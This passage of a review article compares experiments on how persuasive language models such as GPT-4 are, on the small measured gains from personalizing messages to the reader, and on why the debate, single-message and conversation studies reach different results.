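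The participants who debated GPT-4 were also paid to stay for the whole debate. In Science Media Centre Spain's *In online debates, GPT-4 can be more persuasive than humans* (2025), the computer scientist David Losada pointed to the rigid debate format and to a sample mainly of Americans who regularly take part in online studies. He also doubted that a persuader could easily obtain details such as ethnicity or political affiliation in real life. Salvi told Dolan that GPT-4's performance in "the wild chaos of real online discourse" remained an open question.

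By late 2026 this question had become a dispute about AI persuasion in general. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, accepts that AI systems beat experts in studies but says this has not carried over to the real world. He reasons that if every campaign and intelligence agency had access to superhuman persuasion, its effects should be visible by now. He explains their absence by saying that AI systems "can't make you listen". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that the advantage probably does not extend outside the lab, but stresses how difficult this is to know.

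Salvi, however, told Dolan that superhuman AI persuasion was "already a reality". He conceded there was no evidence that AI played a significant role in the 2024 elections, but argued that such influence is hard to trace. Hackenburg and colleagues note that political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations, and that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week. They also acknowledge that a 14-minute conversation is hard to reproduce when nobody is paying for it.

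Chen and colleagues tried to include the cost of reaching people in their estimates. Simon reports that they estimated a cost of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter for AI, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. Hedrih (2026) adds in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* that they found traditional methods currently work better at scale, so AI's lower cost per voter does not yet let a campaign reach more voters. The lack of real-world cases is good evidence against the most dramatic predictions, but weaker evidence against an effect of a point or two, which would be hard to separate from everything else that influences an election.

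## Why larger studies found little gain from personalization

Salvi and colleagues estimated that the profile raised GPT-4's odds of a higher final score by about 50%, but the estimate was imprecise because it rested on only 300 people. Three larger studies also gave a language model information about some people and withheld it for others. Two found no detectable gain from personalization, and the largest found a small but real gain.

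### Single messages

Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, asked 8,587 people for demographic and political details and added their answers to GPT-4's prompt during the survey. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four issues. Some people received a message tailored to their own traits, some received one tailored to traits they did not have, and others received a generic message, the best GPT-4 could write without information about the reader. The table shows how many percentage points each type of message moved opinion compared with a control group.

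| Issue | Right traits | Generic | Wrong traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 |

Correctly targeted messages were on average 1.37 points less persuasive than generic ones, a gap that chance could explain (p = 0.226). A rough calculation from that p-value gives an interval from 3.6 points worse to 0.9 points better. The result is therefore compatible with a small benefit from targeting on these issues, but not with a large one.

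Each additional trait in the prompt added an estimated 0.13 points (p = 0.20), and messages based on nine traits were not reliably better than those based on one. No trait stood out as especially useful. People aged 46 or older responded more to targeted messages than younger people did, but this was one of several subgroup comparisons, so the difference could be due to chance.

GPT-4 did use the profiles. On NATO, messages written for the wrong traits had almost no effect, while messages written for the right traits moved opinion by 5.62 points (p < 0.001). Hackenburg and Margetts suggest several reasons why messages for the right traits still did no better than a generic message. The best arguments may concern the issue itself, regardless of who is reading. GPT-4 may also be wrong about what particular groups believe, or be right about a group's average opinion but write as if every Democrat,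 for example, shared it.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with Americans, one on immigration (1,862 people) and one on the place of teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819 people). GPT-4 used one of four approaches: a generic message, a targeted message, a six-turn conversation in which it argued directly, or a six-turn "motivational interview" that drew out people's own reasons for changing their minds. All four moved attitudes by roughly 2.5 to 4 points, and neither targeting nor conversation had a clear advantage, although the researchers had expected the targeted message to beat the generic one and the conversations to beat both.

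The experiments had enough participants to detect differences of 2 points or more, but the whole effect of a message is only about 3 points. Targeting would have had to make a message at least 50% more persuasive for the researchers to reliably detect the improvement.

When Argyle and colleagues mapped the messages by similarity, the full texts of the generic and targeted versions formed separate clusters, but one-sentence summaries of their main arguments overlapped heavily. GPT-4 had apparently changed its presentation more than its arguments. Salvi, though, thought the advantage of personalization in the debates came from the choice of argument. If he was right, these experiments are a weak test of what made personalization work there.

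### Live conversations

Both of these studies personalized only single messages, so they do not rule out a gain from personalization in conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Across three experiments, 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom talked with one of 19 language models, which argued for one of 707 political positions. The conversations lasted an average of seven turns and nine minutes. People rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers randomly decided whether the model received personal information about them.

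They tried three ways of using that information:

- **Prompting.** The model received the person's initial rating and their written explanation of it.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained models further on successful earlier conversations, about half of which included personal information. This covered the person's opinion and reasons, plus nine other items such as age, ideology, party and trust in AI.
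- **Personalized selection.** A second model, called a reward model, used the same information to predict which of 12 or 20 possible replies would be most persuasive, and the system sent that one.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that personalization added 0.43 points of opinion change on average, with an interval from 0.22 to 0.64. Conversations without it moved opinion by 8.5 points, so personalization made the models about 5% more persuasive. When they split the data into 11 comparisons by experiment, type of model and training, the estimates ranged from −0.20 to +0.94, and four were statistically significant.

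This effect is small, but it is not a null result. Hackenburg and colleagues take it as support for the claim that personalization makes AI more persuasive, and note that small effects can matter at scale. It is also compatible with both earlier studies, because a gain of 0.43 points lies inside the rough interval for Hackenburg and Margetts's result and is far below the 2 points that Argyle and colleagues could reliably detect.

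Other changes to the models usually mattered more:

| Change | Added persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Personalization, all methods | +0.43 |
| Reward model, commercial models | +0.63 |
| Prompt to use facts and evidence, compared with a basic prompt | +2.29 |
| Reward model, open-source models | +2.32 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with the August 2024 version | +3.50 |

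Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight prompting strategies, and the prompt to use facts worked best. Moral reframing, a kind of tailoring that fits an argument to the audience's moral values, did 0.78 points worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Prompts that produced more checkable claims also tended to persuade more, with a correlation of 0.77, although its interval ran from 0.09 to 0.99. Each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. On that estimate, personalization added as much persuasion as between one and two extra claims.

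The newer GPT-4o was less accurate when prompted to use facts, with 62% of its claims accurate compared with 78% under the other prompts. Telling a model to invent information did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims than a reason the claims persuaded people.

The advantage of facts over personalization may also depend on the model. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) gave four newer models the same prompt to use facts and found no overall benefit. The prompt made three of them slightly more persuasive but made GPT-4.1 less persuasive. GPT-4.1 raised the share of people who took its side by 17.1 percentage points with a plain prompt, but by only 12.7 with the prompt to use facts.

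### Psychological traits

Personalization can help only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose one argument moves half of an audience by 6 points and the other half by 4, while a second argument does the reverse. A persuader who knows nothing about the audience will average 5 points with either argument, while one who matches the argument to each person will average 6. If the same argument worked best on everyone, personalization would add nothing. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret their small gain as evidence that people differ little in which arguments persuade them most.

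In the example, the matched argument beats the mismatched one by 2 points but the uninformed choice by only 1. Some of the best-known positive results come from comparing matched messages with mismatched ones, so they may overstate how much personalization improves on a good generic message.

Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, ran seven experiments with 1,788 people in total. They first had GPT-3 write pairs of iPhone ads, such as one for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and one for someone "reserved and quiet". Participants judged which ad in each pair was more effective and took a personality test. Extraverted people tended to prefer the extraverted ad, and the researchers found the same kind of match for openness and conscientiousness, but not for agreeableness. The pattern held in a second experiment with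 471 people, even when participants knew that an AI had tailored the ads to personality types. Later experiments tested exercise and climate appeals, and other traits, including moral values.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, had language models rewrite political ads for people high or low in openness to experience. About 800 people in the United Kingdom rated the ads from each model. Participants found ChatGPT's ads more persuasive when the ads matched their personality. The result for the older GPT-3 narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Simchon and colleagues called the effects "rather small", but estimated from a simulation that matching would lead about 2,500 more people in every 100,000 to rate an ad above the midpoint of the scale.

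These ratings measure how persuasive an ad seems, which is different from whether it changes people's minds. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025) again found higher ratings for ads that matched people's personalities, in three studies with 1,767 people, and warnings did not remove the difference. They acknowledge that researchers dispute whether such ratings show which messages work. Simchon and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.41 between perceived persuasiveness and attitudes or intentions. The two are related, but loosely enough that an ad can seem well suited to a reader without changing their opinion.

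Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz, two of the researchers behind the ChatGPT experiments, published a letter disagreeing with Hackenburg and Margetts about their null result. *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) describes the letter as arguing that GPT-4 had barely personalized the messages and that "simple sociodemographics" were the wrong data to give it. Teeny and Matz favored richer psychological information. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study of conversational AI, attributes to them the view that tailoring to a trait should not help if people give that trait little weight themselves.

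Hackenburg and Margetts accepted that the evidence of tailoring was marginal. They had never concluded that AI could not make personalization work, and had expected that better models or methods might succeed. But they found the objection to demographic data "puzzling", because traits such as party, race and age strongly shape political attitudes and are the ones campaigns can actually obtain. They added that their study had measured changes in attitude in a randomized experiment, unlike several of the studies Teeny and Matz cited.

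Hackenburg and Margetts have the better argument about what an ordinary campaign could do with GPT-4, but Teeny and Matz may still be right about what richer data would allow. Thin data cannot explain why the debates had a different result, since Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 only six demographic and political facts. The 2025 conversations also weaken Teeny and Matz's objection. The models had people's opinions and their reasons in their own words, which is much richer than a list of demographics, yet personalization made them only slightly more persuasive. They did not, however, have personality profiles.

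### The wider literature

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared language models with human persuaders. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations (interval −0.05 to 0.09), which is practically nothing. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, and most of the comparisons used single messages, several of them written by GPT-3. GPT-4's success in the debates was therefore unusual among the early studies, though newer systems have since beaten expert humans.

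The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues cannot show whether personalization helps, because they found only one study that had used it, the debate experiment itself. Their literature search ended in May 2025, and their criteria required a human comparison, which the large personalization experiments did not have.

Results from 2026 remain mixed. In the two donation experiments of *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), appeals written for the wrong kind of reader consistently did worst, but correctly personalized appeals raised more than generic ones in only one of them. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) also calls the evidence on conversations mixed, and *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) contrasts GPT-4's success in the debates with the larger studies that found little benefit.

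Some researchers have nevertheless treated the benefit of personalization as settled. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) refers to a "consensus on the decisive role of personalization" and attributes the 81.2% increase in odds to it, but that figure compares personalized GPT-4 with human opponents. The 2026 study then personalized the texts from all of its models in the same way, so it cannot show what personalization added.

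### Reconciling the results

The studies differ in nearly every part of their design.

| Study | Format | Information about the person | Comparison | Outcome | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Timed debate with assigned sides | Six demographic and political facts | GPT-4 without the facts | Agreement, 1 to 5 | 300 people in this comparison, US |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Single message | Up to nine demographic and political traits | Generic message, or wrong traits | Opinion, in percentage points | 8,587, US |
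| Argyle and colleagues | Single message, where targeted | Answers from the start of the survey | Generic message | Opinion, in percentage points | 1,862 and 1,819, US |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Conversation of up to ten turns | Opinion and reasons, often with nine other items | Conversation without the information | Agreement, 0 to 100 | 76,977, UK |
| Matz and colleagues | Ads and short appeals | Psychological traits | At first, ads for the opposite trait | At first, which ad seemed more effective | 1,788 over seven experiments |
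| Simchon and colleagues | Political ads | Openness to experience | Ads that matched less well | Perceived persuasiveness, 1 to 5 | About 800 per language model, UK |

The 50% increase in the debates can't be compared directly with the 0.43-point gain in the 2025 study, because the first is a change in odds and the second is an average shift in percentage points on an opinion scale. A 50% increase in odds raises a probability of 50% to 60%, but a probability of 5% only to about 7%. An average gain of 0.43 points could mean that everybody moved by slightly less than half a point, or that one person in a hundred moved by 43 points and nobody else moved.

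A rough comparison is possible by expressing both effects in standard deviations, that is, relative to how much people's final opinions varied. The model Salvi and colleagues used assumes that opinions on its hidden scale vary with a standard deviation of $\pi/\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.81, among people in the same condition with the same starting score. An odds ratio of 1.50 therefore corresponds to

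$$\frac{\ln 1.50}{\pi/\sqrt{3}} \approx \frac{0.405}{1.81} \approx 0.22 \text{ standard deviations}$$

Judging from the published standard errors, final ratings in the 2025 conversations had a standard deviation of about 16 points among people with the same initial opinion. The 0.43-point gain from personalization is therefore about 0.03 standard deviations, equivalent to an increase in odds of roughly 5%. The estimate from the debates is about eight times as large, but its rough interval, from +2% to +120%, narrowly includes +5%.

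Chance could explain much of the remaining gap, because significant results from small experiments tend to overestimate effects. If the profile really raised the odds by 5%, Salvi and colleagues would have needed about 20,000 people in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Personalization might also really have helped more in the debates. In an ordinary conversation, people tell the model what they think and why, so even a model without a profile can adapt to them. The debaters argued for assigned sides, so their arguments might not have reflected their real opinions. A profile that included political affiliation may have given GPT-4 information it could not get from the debate.

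GPT-4 also had only one or two sentences at each stage. With so little space, choosing the right argument may matter a great deal, whereas a model in a longer conversation can try several and see which work. This difference would explain why targeting failed in 200-word messages only if those messages also had room for enough arguments to suit most readers.

Differences between countries or models are less convincing explanations. The participants in the 2025 study were British, but two studies of Americans, one by Hackenburg and Margetts and the other by Argyle and colleagues, also found no detectable gain, and both used GPT-4. The effects of assigned sides and short replies are easier to test. Researchers could repeat the debates, letting some people defend their real opinions and allowing GPT-4 longer replies in some debates.
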